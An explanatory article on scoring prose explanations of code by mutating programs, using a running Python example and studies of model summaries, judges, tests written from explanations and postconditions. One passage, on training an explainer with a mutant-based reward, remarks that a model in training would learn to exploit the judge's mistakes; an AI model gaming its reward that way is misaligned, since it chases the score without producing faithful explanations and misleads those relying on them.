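# Testing code explanations with mutants: fixed operators, language models and claim-by-claim targeting

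## Why changing a program can test an explanation of it

A code explanation is a prose account of what a piece of software does, such as the comment above a function or the summary at the top of a code review. Language models now write many of them. One way to check an explanation is to change the program and see whether the explanation still fits. If the program behaves differently but the explanation fits just as well as before, the explanation did not specify the behaviour that changed. The method and most of its vocabulary come from mutation testing, which programmers have long used to find out how good their tests are.

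A wrong explanation can mislead software tools as well as human readers. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *SONAR*, point out that coding tools and agents now take code summaries as input when they translate programs, write tests or look for bugs. They also measured which qualities of a summary were associated with better performance by language models on four such tasks. Correctness had the strongest association, while fluency and conciseness, which human developers value, mostly had no significant one.

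### Plausible and faithful explanations

Model-written explanations typically go wrong by describing what the code appears meant to do, rather than what it does. In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) used a function called `get_min`, which returns the first element of a heap, a data structure that keeps its smallest element in front. They changed one index so that the function returned the last element instead. GPT-4 summarised both versions as "This method returns the smallest element in the heap." The function's name and the usual behaviour of a heap both suggest that summary, but it is wrong for the changed version. In another program, they made a function print the contents of customers' shopping carts but left the old label "Wallet: " in place, and GPT-4 still reported that it printed wallet balances. Newer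 models make this mistake less often, but they still make it. On short human-written programs, GPT-4's summaries reflected 49.3% of the changes and GPT-5.2's reflected 85.3%.

Some summaries in the same study missed a change without containing anything false. Khatib and colleagues removed the return value from a helper function that finds the root of a set, which breaks the surrounding program. The summaries of the original and changed versions were both true, but neither described what the function returned, so they didn't reveal the change.

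*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation of a model's output plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning by which the model reached that output. An explanation of code is instead faithful if it accurately describes what the program does when it runs, regardless of how the explainer, the model that wrote the explanation, arrived at it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) says researchers often confuse these two senses, and it separates faithfulness to a model's input from faithfulness to the model's internal reasoning. Code explanations fall under the first, with the program as the input.

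An explanation of a program is much easier to test than an explanation of a model's decision, because anyone can run the program. Nobody can directly observe a model's decision process, so researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions and can disagree, as the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because people who cannot see a model's reasoning can only report how convincing they find the explanation. This objection is much weaker for code, where a person can try an input and look at the result, but it still fully applies to a reviewer who only reads the summary and finds it sensible.

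### Mutation testing

Mutation testing, which Richard Lipton proposed as a student in 1971, plants bugs in a program to check whether its tests would catch them. A tool makes a copy of the program, called a mutant, with one deliberate change, usually a small one such as replacing a `-` with a `+`. The tool then runs the tests on the mutant. If at least one test distinguishes the mutant from the original, the tests have killed it; otherwise it survives. A witness input is an input on which the two programs observably behave differently, and a test can kill a mutant only by supplying one.

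The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) gives two reasons a mutant can survive. The tests may lack a witness input, one on which the mutant and the original behave differently, in which case the programmer should add one. Or the mutant may be equivalent, meaning that its code differs from the original's but no witness input exists because it behaves the same. In the chapter's example, a program stores characters in a buffer and stops with an error when `pos >= BUFLEN-2`, and a mutant replaces `>=` with `==`. Because `pos` increases by one at a time, it always equals the limit before it can exceed it, so the two versions behave the same on every input.

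Equivalent mutants distort the score. In the same chapter, a test suite kills one mutant out of four, or 25%, but one out of three once the equivalent mutant is excluded. No general procedure can find all equivalent mutants, because whether two programs behave alike is undecidable. Filters catch some, but according to *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025), others will always get through. Equivalent mutants can be very common among survivors. In *MutDafny* (2025), a study that mutated programs to look for weak spots in their formal specifications, researchers examined 284 surviving mutants by hand. They found that 157 were equivalent to the original and 77 exposed a real weakness, but they could not classify the other 50.

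### The explanation in place of the tests

An explanation can take the place of the test suite. Just as a test suite kills a mutant when some test fails on it, an explanation rejects a mutant when some part of the explanation is false of it. If the mutant behaves differently from the original but the explanation is true of both, the mutant survives, and a reader can't learn about the difference from the explanation.

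Li and Shin (2024), in *Mutation-based Consistency Testing for Evaluating the Code Understanding Capability of LLMs*, took programs with correct descriptions, mutated the programs but not the descriptions, and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether the two still matched. They were testing the models, so they relied on the original descriptions being correct. When the explanation is being tested instead, whoever decides whether it matches the code has to be reliable.

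A short Python function will serve as the running example.

```python
def top_scores(scores, k, floor):
    kept = [s for s in scores if s >= floor]
    kept.sort(reverse=True)
    return kept[:k]
```

The first line of the body builds a new list of the scores at or above `floor`. The second sorts that list in descending order, and the third returns its first `k` entries. An explanation of the function makes five claims, a claim being one statement that can be true or false of the program by itself:

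1. The function keeps scores equal to `floor`.
2. The highest scores come first.
3. It returns at most `k` scores.
4. It keeps duplicates.
5. It leaves the caller's list unchanged.

All five claims are true if `k` is not negative. With `k = -1`, Python would return everything except the last entry, and claim 3 would be false. In claims 1 and 4, "keeps" means that the function does not filter the score out, though the cut at `k` may still remove it.

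Splitting the explanation into claims helps locate its errors. In *ReFEree* (Bae, Na and colleagues, 2026), annotators checked 300 model-written summaries of real-world functions, and 35% of the factual inconsistencies they marked were misdescriptions of what the code did. A single score for a whole summary doesn't show which part is wrong, so *ReFEree* scores each sentence separately. Scoring each claim is finer still, since one sentence can contain two claims.

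The mutant that changes `>=` to `>` gives a different result from the original when both are called with `scores = [70, 90, 70, 50]`, `k = 2` and `floor = 70`. The original keeps 70, 90 and 70, sorts them into `[90, 70, 70]` and returns `[90, 70]`. The mutant keeps only the 90 and returns `[90]`. Claim 1 is false of the mutant because the mutant drops scores equal to `floor`. The other four claims are still true of it. For instance, it still keeps duplicates above `floor`.

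Most inputs would have shown nothing. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing*, sort surviving mutants that are not equivalent into three groups, and this one mutant can land in any of them, depending on the input:

- With an empty list, the program never reaches the changed comparison.
- With `[80, 90]`, it makes the comparison, but no score equals 70 and both versions keep the same list.
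- With the original four scores and `k = 1`, the two versions do build different lists, and then the cut at `k` hides the difference: both return `[90]`.

A witness input for this mutant needs a score equal to `floor` and fewer than `k` scores above it. Someone who tried a few casually chosen inputs could well conclude that the mutant was equivalent and discard a good test of claim 1.

### True, and also informative

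Mutants can measure how well an explanation distinguishes a program from others, which a check on the original program cannot. For example, "The function returns a list" is true of `top_scores`, but also of many other functions. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses sets to distinguish between soundness and completeness in formal specifications, which are machine-checkable statements of what a program does. Let P be the set of input-output pairs that the program can produce and S the set that the specification allows. The specification is sound, meaning true of the program, when P ⊆ S. It is complete when S ⊆ P, meaning it allows nothing the program cannot do. The same definitions work for prose if "output" includes side effects such as a change to the caller's list.

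Completeness is much harder for language models than correctness. *POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) tested five models on writing postconditions, formal statements of what must hold when a method finishes, for 420 methods from real projects. A set of postconditions counted as correct if the original method satisfied it throughout the developers' tests, and as complete if every mutant also violated it. GPT-5, the strongest of the five on completeness, produced complete sets at most 17% of the time in Python and 43% in Java. For most of the models, fewer than half of the correct sets were complete.

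For explanations the corresponding measure is the rejection rate:

> rejection rate = valid mutants of which the explanation is false ÷ all valid mutants

A mutant is valid if it runs and has a witness input. The measure applies only to explanations that are true of the original. Suppose there are two mutants of `top_scores`, the one with `>` and another that drops `reverse=True` and so returns the lowest qualifying scores first. The five-claim explanation is false of both, so it scores 1. "It returns up to `k` of the highest scores" is true of the original but also of the mutant with `>`, so it scores 0.5. "It returns the average score" is false of the original and both mutants, so it would score 1 if explanations did not have to be true of the original.

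A rejection rate of 1 may not be ideal. An explanation that restated every line of code would reject every valid mutant but leave the reader with as much to read. Dristi and Dwyer count abstraction, the avoidance of low-level detail, among the virtues of a summary. Omitting a behaviour can be a defect or good judgement, depending on the behaviour, but it lowers the rejection rate whenever a mutant changes that behaviour. How well the rate measures an explanation's quality therefore depends heavily on where the mutants come from.

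### Three sources of mutants

A fixed operator is a rule that makes the same kind of syntactic change wherever it applies, such as swapping a comparison or deleting a statement. PIT, a widely used Java tool included in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, has 29 such operators. A model-written mutant comes from prompting a language model for a fault, in the hope that it will resemble programmers' real bugs. A claim-targeted mutant is designed to make one named claim in the explanation false while leaving the others true.

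*Intent-Based Mutation Testing* is the closest published work to claim-targeted mutants. In it, Hamidi, Khanfir and Papadakis (2026) change a program's natural-language description, then have a model write code for the changed description. However, they wanted better tests and did not try to keep the rest of the description true.

### A possible training signal

A score of this kind could also be used to train an explainer. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several outputs, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than fifty papers on such rewards. For writing descriptions of code, the usual reward was similarity to a human-written reference, measured by BLEU or ROUGE, which count shared words and phrases. According to the survey, these metrics capture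 overlap in wording more directly than correctness. When Bae and colleagues compared BLEU with human ratings of factual consistency, the average correlation was only 0.017 for Python and 0.068 for Java.

"Keeps scores above `floor`" and "keeps scores at or above `floor`" share nearly all their words, so a word-counting reward barely distinguishes them. But `top_scores` keeps scores equal to `floor` and its mutant drops them, so each phrase is true of only one of the two programs.

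Huang and colleagues come closest to training on a rejection rate. Their model writes specifications in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. If a specification verifies as true of the program, the reward is the share of impossible input-output pairs that it rules out. Suppose a function returns the largest element of an array, or −1 if the array is empty. The specification "the result is at least as large as every element", for non-empty arrays only, rejects one of four wrong pairs and scores 0.25. Among the pairs it allows is a result of 100 for the array `[3, 1, 4, 1, 5]`. A specification that also requires the result to be an element of the array scores 0.75 and misses only the empty case. On a benchmark unlike the training data, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way showed relative improvements over ordinary fine-tuning of about 50% in verification success and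 26% in completeness.

That is encouraging for explanations, with two reservations. Huang and colleagues mutate the program's outputs rather than the program itself, which is simpler than producing a working mutant. They also use a verifier to establish that a specification is true before they reward it for completeness. English prose has no such verifier, so a person, a model or an executed check has to judge whether the explanation fits the original program and each mutant. A model in training would learn to exploit that judge's mistakes.

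## Turning a changed program into a verdict on the explanation

Once there is a mutant, someone still has to decide whether the explanation fits it. Researchers have done this in four main ways:

- Compare fresh explanations. The explainer describes the original and, separately, the mutant. A reader then tries to tell from the two texts what changed.
- Ask a judge. A person or a model sees the mutant next to the explanation of the original and looks for a mismatch.
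- Run tests written from the explanation. A model reads the explanation without the code and writes tests for the behaviour it describes. The tests then run on both programs.
- Check each claim as a condition. A model or a programmer translates each claim into a condition that a computer can evaluate, then checks it on runs of both programs.

Comparing fresh explanations tests the explainer, because both texts are new, while asking a judge largely tests the judge. The two methods that run code come closest to testing the explanation itself, though a poor translation from prose into code can still invalidate the result.

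### Comparing fresh explanations

Khatib and colleagues used this procedure to compare GPT-4 with GPT-5.2. Given `top_scores` and its mutant with `>`, a careful explainer would write "at or above `floor`" for the original and "above `floor`" for the mutant. If it wrote "filters the scores by `floor`" both times, a reader could not see the change. The result shows how the explainer tends to describe code, but it can't be used to judge an explanation already in someone's codebase, because the procedure never uses that explanation.

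A difference between the two texts also proves little by itself. A language model may describe the same code differently each time, or respond to an irrelevant detail. The procedure therefore needs control edits that leave the program's behaviour unchanged, such as renaming `kept` to `selected`. These may change the explanation's wording but should not change its substance. Suppose an explainer changes its account for 80% of mutants. That result is impressive if the account changes for only 2% of the harmless edits, but nearly worthless if it changes for 75%. A harsher control would rename `top_scores` to `average_scores`. If the explainer then describes an average, it is relying on the name instead of reading the code.

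Such edits made older models much worse at fault localisation, the task of finding the line that contains a bug. In *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025) planted four types of fault, such as a loop that ends one step early or late, in 1,307 Python and Java programs that came with written specifications. They asked ten language models to find the faulty line and dropped any task that no model solved, since the specification might have had too little detail. Whenever a model found a fault, they made harmless edits to the faulty program, such as adding dead code or misleading comments and variable names, and asked the same model again. Across 750,013 tasks, the models missed 78% of the faults they had previously found.

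One of the programs places queens on a chessboard so that none can attack another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the planted fault, a loop that stopped one row too early. The researchers then renamed the function from `solveNQueens` to `howManyQueens`, renamed the variable `board` to `final_result`, and added the comment "This function checks how many queens are on the board." After these changes, Claude misidentified a correct line in another function as the fault.

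The position of a fault also mattered. Of the faults that models located correctly, 56% were in the first quarter of the program and only 6% in the last quarter. If explainers read code in the same uneven way, they may miss a mutant near the end of a long function because of its position rather than what it changes.

The 78% probably overstates the effect of the edits, because Haroon and colleagues retested each model only on faults it had already found. A model whose answers vary from run to run would miss some of those faults on a second attempt even if the code had not changed. Asking the explainer twice about identical code would show how much variation to expect.

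Current models are also much steadier, at least on short programs. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (Daxerer, Glock and colleagues, 2026) planted 610 one-line faults in 144 solutions to LeetCode programming exercises and rewrote the faulty programs in five ways. Given only the code and the exercise, agents based on Sol 6.1, Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 located 98.2 to 99.9% of the faults before the rewriting and 96.7 to 99.9% after it. Renaming variables barely affected them. Their accuracy fell most where the rewriting restructured loops or wrapped conditions in double negations.

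The two studies are hard to compare directly because the LeetCode solutions had median lengths of 8 to 19 lines, depending on difficulty, while Haroon and colleagues required programs of at least 50 lines. Both studies scored line numbers rather than explanations. An explanation may well be more sensitive to renaming, since its author can borrow words from names in the code, as GPT-4 seems to have done with `get_min`.

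The way Daxerer and colleagues checked their rewrites would work for explanations as well. They kept a rewritten pair of programs only if it passed three checks:

1. The rewritten correct program passed all the tests.
2. The rewritten faulty program failed the same test assertion as before.
3. Undoing the fault in the rewritten program made it pass again.

Of 3,050 attempted rewrites, 3,022 survived. The first check is enough for someone who only wants harmless edits. The other two let a researcher apply a harmless rewrite and a mutation to the same program and still tell their effects apart.

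Averages can hide instability, so it is better to count changes program by program. In hardware design, *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) reports that neutral identifier names raised the average accuracy of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite by 9.8 points, yet the model got 19.5% of its previously correct answers wrong. Adding parentheses that did not alter the logic caused it to get 27.0% of its previously correct answers wrong.

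### Asking a judge

Li and Shin's consistency prompt, which asks a model whether code and description match, is a procedure of this kind. It uses the actual explanation and needs no working test environment. But when the judge accepts a mutant, the verdict alone doesn't show whether the explanation was too vague to rule the mutant out or the judge made a mistake. Suppose the explanation is "returns up to `k` of the highest scores at or above `floor`" and the judge accepts the mutant with `>`. The explanation was precise enough to rule that mutant out, so the judge was wrong. With a vaguer explanation, the judge might have been right to accept it.

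Early models were poor at judging whether comments were accurate. In *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024) asked GPT-3.5 Li and Shin's question about 141 comments it had written. Its answers had no statistically significant relationship with the comments' accuracy, with or without step-by-step reasoning. Seven other automatic methods, including detectors built for this purpose and measures of textual similarity, did no better.

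The wording of the question can also affect the verdict. Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues (2026), in *CASCADE*, asked GPT-4.1 mini about 71 Java methods with wrong documentation and the 71 corrected versions. When they asked whether code and documentation were consistent, the model objected to 67% of the wrong versions and 58% of the corrected ones. When they asked whether there was an inconsistency, it objected to 54% and 42%. Neither wording separated the two groups well. Judging by the model's written reasons, the answers may have differed because the first question drew complaints about style and missing details, while the second made the model look for a specific wrong word or line.

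Some mismatches are hard to find by reading. The documentation of `startsWithAny`, a method in a widely used Java library, described its matching as case-insensitive when it was case-sensitive. The comparison happens several calls deeper, in code that a judge looking only at the method would not see.

GPT-4.1 mini is a small model by current standards, and the fault-localisation results suggest that newer judges would do much better. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) also found that models mostly predict a program's output reliably after harmless rewrites, although some of the exceptions were frontier models. Anyone who uses a judge can first measure its errors on mutants for which the correct answer is already known from running the code.

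### Running tests written from the explanation

Given the five-claim explanation and the signature `top_scores(scores, k, floor)`, a model might write this test for claim 1:

```python
assert top_scores([70, 90], 2, 70) == [90, 70]
```

The original program passes the test. The mutant with `>` returns `[90]` and fails, so the explanation rejects it. The failing test also gives a witness input that anyone can rerun.

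The test writer should not see the code. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) compared tests for 24 faulty programs. When the test writer had explicit rules from a specification, it exposed all 24, whether or not it saw the code. Without the rules, it exposed 7 when it couldn't see the code and none when it could, because it then wrote tests that matched the faulty behaviour. A test writer with only a vague explanation would be in much the same position as one without rules.

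Kang and colleagues were early to apply the idea to model-written comments. They had StarCoder, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 describe 180 public Java methods and checked all 540 comments by hand. At least half of StarCoder's comments contained an inaccuracy, as did about a third of GPT-3.5's and a fifth of GPT-4's.

A test pipeline then checked GPT-3.5's comments. A model broke each comment into properties of the form "WHEN [condition], THEN the method does [behavior]" and then wrote three tests for each property. Its input included the method's signature, the class's constructors and some example tests, but not the method's body. One comment described a method as returning `null` for an unknown column key, and the resulting test failed because the method raised an exception.

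A failed test might be the test writer's fault, so Kang and colleagues treated each result as evidence. Let p₁ be the chance that a test passes if the comment is accurate, and p₂ the chance that it passes if the comment is inaccurate, with p₁ larger than p₂. After n passes and m failures, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the comment is accurate:

> odds = prior odds × (p₁ / p₂)ⁿ × ((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₂))ᵐ

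If p₁ were 0.9 and p₂ were 0.8, each pass would multiply the odds by only 1.125 and each failure would halve them, so it would take about six passes to offset one failure. In the experiment, the ranking worked best when one failure outweighed ten passes. Kang and colleagues attribute this to their labelling, which marked a whole comment inaccurate if it contained a single false statement, even if every other statement led to passing tests. The formula also treats the tests as independent, which is doubtful for three tests of the same property.

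The method worked, but not very well. Given one accurate comment and one that misdescribed the code's behaviour, it ranked the accurate one higher about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One possible cut-off would have removed 46% of the inaccurate comments and kept 72% of the correct ones. Some failures came from the environment, such as a missing data file, and others from properties the model had made up. For example, one comment said only that a method was deprecated and might be removed in future, but the model wrote a test checking that calling it had no effect.

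Kiecker and colleagues added a second stage to screen out bad tests. Their tool, CASCADE, first takes tests written from the documentation and runs them on the real code. If any fail, a model writes a new implementation from the documentation, without seeing the real one, and the tool runs the same tests on the new code. It reports an inconsistency only if at least one test fails on the real code and passes on the new code, and no test does the reverse.

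For `startsWithAny`, a good test checks that "HELLO World!" counts as starting with "hell". This test fails on the real, case-sensitive code and passes on new code that follows the documentation, so the tool reports a problem. A mistaken test might require the string to start with every prefix in the list. That test fails on both versions, so the tool ignores it. If a test passes on the real code and fails on the new code, the new code is probably wrong, and the tool reports nothing.

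To evaluate the tool, the researchers read 4,474 commits in open-source Java projects to find corrections to wrong documentation. They found 71 inconsistent pairs of code and documentation whose code they could still run. The corrected versions and other methods from the same classes supplied 814 consistent pairs.

| CASCADE on 71 inconsistent and 71 consistent pairs | Inconsistencies found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
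|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on the real code only | 41 | 27 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Both stages | 15 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.21 |

Precision is the share of reports that are right, and recall is the share of real inconsistencies that the tool reports. The second stage removed nearly all the false alarms, but also most of the correct reports. Most misses happened because the tests didn't compile or no test covered the relevant behaviour. Precision also depends on how common inconsistencies are. It fell to 0.39 when only a tenth of the pairs were inconsistent, because a false-alarm rate of about 4% produces many false alarms when most methods are correct.

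In real Java, C# and Rust projects, CASCADE found 13 previously unknown inconsistencies that were serious enough to report, and developers have since fixed 10 of them. Of the 74 inconsistencies the tool flagged in the nine projects that the paper lists, 44 were false alarms and 17 were real but minor. This part of the study used an older model, and much of the documentation was poor.

One of the Rust cases shows a difficulty with using such tests on explanations. The documentation for a function called `set_value` didn't mention that it returned the difference between the old and new values. The model assumed that the function would return the new value, so the generated tests failed. The documentation was incomplete rather than false, and the tests exposed the gap because of the model's assumption.

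An evaluator scoring an explanation with mutants can use the original program for part of the screening. A test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant counts as a rejection. If a test fails on the original, either the test or the explanation is wrong, and a second implementation written from the explanation could help to decide which, unless it shares a mistake with the tests. Both false alarms in the table happened because the documentation left something unspecified and the model made the same wrong assumption in the tests and the second implementation.

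### Checking each claim as a condition

A test fixes one input and its correct output. A condition applies to any input, so the person running the check needs to supply only inputs. Here are conditions for four of the five claims about `top_scores`:

```python
def check(program, scores, k, floor):
    before = list(scores)
    result = program(scores, k, floor)
    above = sum(s > floor for s in before)
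    return {
        1: floor not in before or above >= k or floor in result,
        2: result == sorted(result, reverse=True),
        3: len(result) <= k,
        5: scores == before,
    }
```

The condition for claim 1 is true if no score equals `floor`, if higher scores already fill all `k` places, or if `floor` appears in the result. Claim 5 needs a copy of the list made before the call, because a program that alters the list leaves no original to compare it with. Claim 4 would need a longer condition, because the cut at `k` can legitimately remove duplicates.

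With `scores = [70, 90, 70, 50]`, `k = 2` and `floor = 70`, the original program satisfies all four conditions. The mutant with `>` violates only the first, which shows directly which claim it broke.

These are postconditions. Claim 3 also needs a precondition (a restriction on the inputs) because it holds only if `k` is not negative. *CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses executable preconditions and postconditions to assess how well models capture a program's intended behaviour.

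A condition can easily be weaker than the claim it stands for. Condition 2 checks that the result is in descending order. The mutant that drops `reverse=True` returns the lowest qualifying scores first, so claim 2 is false of it. But with the input above and `k = 1`, it returns `[70]`, which meets the condition because a list of one element is always in order. A larger `k` or a stricter condition would expose this mutant.

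Zhang, Wang and Zhai (2025), in *Breaking the Myth*, tested how well a model can write such conditions from documentation. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 1,500 examples. Its input was a method's documentation and signature and an outline of related classes, but no method bodies. For each condition, they renamed the method and replaced it with a wrapper that called the original and raised an error if the condition was false. They then ran the project's own tests, so every call to the method in those tests also checked the condition. They used Defects4J, a collection of historical bugs in Java projects, with a faulty and a fixed version for each.

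On a single attempt, 43.0% of the model's conditions held throughout the tests of the fixed version, close to GPT-4o's 44.0%. With ten attempts, the model produced at least one such condition for 80.5% of the tasks. But its conditions distinguished the faulty version from the fixed one for only 80 of 726 bugs, or 11.0%. GPT-4o's conditions did so for 86 bugs, and those of the best model in the comparison did so for 92.

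The low figure could mean that the documentation omitted the behaviour the bug affected, or that the conditions were weaker than the documentation. The experiment does not separate these explanations, and a low rejection rate would be ambiguous in the same way.

The opposite error is also possible. One method in the study converts a tooltip to HTML and has to escape special characters such as `<`. An earlier system wrote a condition that ignored escaping. The fine-tuned model started with the same condition, then corrected it to account for escaping. This correction is useful for finding bugs, but the method's comment doesn't mention escaping. A test meant to score the comment would therefore give it credit for a requirement the model supplied.

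### The score

An explanation is scored only if it is true of the original program, and its score is its rejection rate. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, had earlier used correctness and completeness in much the same way to score postconditions that models write from informal descriptions. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM driven User Intent Formalization*, notes that language models also wrote the mutants for the 2023 study.

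Suppose someone makes seven mutants of `top_scores`. One replaces `[:k]` with `[0:k]`, which means the same thing in Python, so they discard it as equivalent. Another replaces the second line with `kept = kept.sort(reverse=True)`. Python's `sort` returns `None`, so the last line crashes on every input, and they discard this mutant too. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) describes a convenient automatic filter, which keeps only mutants that pass at least one test and fail at least one.

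Five valid mutants remain. The table shows whether each of three explanations is true of them.

| Program | The five claims | "Returns the best scores" | "Returns up to `k` of the highest scores above `floor`" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | true | true | **false** |
| `>=` becomes `>` | false | true | true |
| `reverse=True` removed | false | false | false |
| `[:k]` becomes `[:k+1]` | false | true | false |
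| Duplicates removed | false | true | false |
| Caller's list sorted in place | false | true | false |
| Score | 5/5 = 1 | 1/5 = 0.2 | none |

The precise explanation rules out every mutant. The vague one is true of the original program, but it rules out only the mutant that returns the lowest scores. The third gets no score because it is false of the original, which also returns scores equal to `floor`. If false explanations were scored too, it would get 4/5 = 0.8, well ahead of the vague one, because it rules out every mutant except the one with `>`, which it describes correctly.

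The last mutant in the table returns the same values as the original and differs only in reordering the caller's list. A check that compared only return values would mistake it for an equivalent mutant and discard it.

A test writer can inflate the vague explanation's score. A model asked to test "returns the best scores" might write `assert top_scores([70, 90], 1, 0) == [90]` because the signature suggests that `k` limits the number of results. The mutant with `[:k+1]` returns `[90, 70]` and fails. The explanation then appears to reject two mutants and scores 0.4, although it doesn't mention a limit.

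*Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* reports a real case of this. In one task, tests written without the specification's rules killed more mutants than tests written with them, because they contained assertions about outputs such as "1h 0m 0s" that went beyond the specification. Those assertions also failed on the correct program. Running the tests on the original first would catch such wrong guesses, but it would not catch a correct guess about `k`.

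The requirement that an explanation be true of the original program is also only as strict as the inputs. If no input contains a score equal to `floor`, the false explanation passes, and the mutant with `>` looks equivalent to the original and is excluded. The false explanation then rejects two of the four remaining mutants, the one without `reverse=True` and the one with `[:k+1]`. It scores 0.5, twice as much as the true explanation "returns the best scores".

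## Mutants made by fixed syntactic operators

An explanation's score depends on the mutants as much as on the inputs. Fixed operators are the oldest way to make mutants. A tool applies the same short list of edits to any program, regardless of its purpose or how anyone has explained it.

### How a tool produces mutants

The tool first parses the program into a syntax tree, where each node represents a piece of code and branches into its parts. In `top_scores`, the condition `s >= floor` becomes a comparison node whose parts are the name `s`, the symbol `>=` and the name `floor`. A fixed operator consists of a pattern that matches the nodes it can change, and one or more replacements. One operator might match every `>=` and replace it with `>`.

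Cosmic Ray's *Implementation* page, from the manual of a Python mutation tool, describes a loop like this:

```text
for each file:
    for each operator:
        for each site where the operator applies:
            change that site in the syntax tree
            turn the tree back into code
            run the tests on the result
```

Each pass changes a single site, so each mutant differs from the original in one place.

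An operator with several replacements produces several mutants at one site. For instance, `>=` can become `>`, `<`, `<=`, `==` or `!=`. Li and Shin obtained 38,018 mutants from solutions to 164 short exercises in six programming languages.

Google limits the number of mutants by making only one per line. To check how much this misses, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues generated every mutant for the lines changed in 1,502 bug fixes (*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, 2021). On more than 90% of the lines with several mutants, the tests killed either all of them or none.

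### The main families

Most tools draw on the same few families of operators:

| Family | Original | Mutant |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic swap | `price + tax` | `price - tax` |
| Comparison swap | `age < 18` | `age >= 18` |
| Logical swap | `paid and shipped` | `paid or shipped` |
| Boundary shift | `age < 18` | `age <= 18` |
| Constant change | `retries = 10` | `retries = 9` |
| Statement deletion | `items.clear()` | (line removed) |

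PIT has eleven operators in its default set, and *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (Stein, Herbold and colleagues, 2021) describes each one. Five of the eleven replace a return value with a fixed one such as `0`, `null` or an empty string. Google uses only five operators in total, and the one that deletes blocks of statements produces the most mutants.

Some operators imitate a known mistake. In the 1970s, Fortran programmers often forgot that a `DO` loop always ran at least once, because the similar `FOR` loop in ALGOL could run zero times. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) therefore includes an operator that runs a `DO` loop as a `FOR` loop without changing its text. The programmer then has to find an input for which this changes the program's result.

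### Running the operators on `top_scores`

With `scores = [70, 90, 70, 50]`, `k = 2` and `floor = 70`, the original function returns `[90, 70]`. This one input is a witness for four different mutants:

| Change | Family | Result | False claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| `>=` becomes `>` | Boundary shift | `[90]` | 1 (keeps scores equal to `floor`) |
| `reverse=True` becomes `reverse=False` | Constant change | `[70, 70]` | 2 (highest scores first) |
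| The sort is deleted | Statement deletion | `[70, 90]` | 2 (highest scores first) |
| `[:k]` becomes `[:k+1]` | Boundary shift | `[90, 70, 70]` | 3 (at most `k` scores) |

The Python tool Poodle has a rule that swaps `True` and `False`, which would produce the second mutant. The last mutant needs an operator that adds 1 to a variable. A tool that alters only numeric literals could not change `[:k]`.

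Other edits to the function are less useful. Deleting its first line makes it crash, and deleting the `return` makes it always return `None`, which almost any explanation would rule out.

Replacing `>=` with each of the other comparison operators exposes a gap in the five-claim explanation. The operators `>`, `<` and `!=` drop scores equal to `floor`, which makes claim 1 false. Claim 1 is still true with `<=`, which keeps scores at or below `floor`, and with `==`, which keeps only scores equal to it. On the example input, both of these mutants return `[70, 70]` and lose the 90. Claims 3, 4 and 5 are also true of them, and so is claim 2 if "the highest scores" means the highest of those kept.

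The explanation omits that the function keeps the scores above `floor` and drops the ones below. Rewording claim 1 as "keeps every score at or above `floor` and no others" would rule out both mutants. Applying every replacement at every site has the advantage that nobody had to suspect this gap to find it. Making one mutant per line, as Google does for tests, could easily have missed it.

None of the mutants so far makes claim 4 or claim 5 false. Claim 4 is that the function doesn't remove duplicates, and claim 5 is that it doesn't alter the caller's list. No particular piece of code makes either claim true, so an operator has nothing to swap or delete. Falsifying claim 4 cleanly requires adding a line such as `kept = list(set(kept))`, and falsifying claim 5 requires adding one that sorts `scores` in place.

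Less common operators can happen to make these claims false, but they make other claims false too. Returning an empty list makes both claim 4 and claim 1 false, so an explanation that doesn't mention duplicates can be enough to reject that mutant. An operator that swaps variable names could turn `kept.sort(reverse=True)` into `scores.sort(reverse=True)`. The function would then reorder the caller's list, contrary to claim 5, and return the kept scores unsorted, contrary to claim 2. An explanation that described only the order of the results would be enough to reject this mutant. Name-swapping operators can also easily quadruple the number of mutants, according to Petrović and colleagues.

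### Competent programmers and the coupling effect

Mutation testing has traditionally relied on two assumptions to explain why such crude edits should reveal much about real mistakes. Both go back to *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978).

The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers "create programs that are close to being correct", in a phrase from 1978 that Stein and colleagues quote. Budd and colleagues turned it into an argument about testing. Let P be a program, f the function it is supposed to compute, and Φ the set of programs close to P. The hypothesis is that either P or some program in Φ computes f. Suppose a tester finds a set of inputs D with two properties:

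1. P gives the correct output on every input in D.
2. Every program in Φ that behaves differently from P gives a different output from P on at least one input in D.

Any program in Φ that behaves differently from P must then be wrong on some input in D, so it cannot compute f. By the hypothesis, P or a program close to it computes f, so P is correct.

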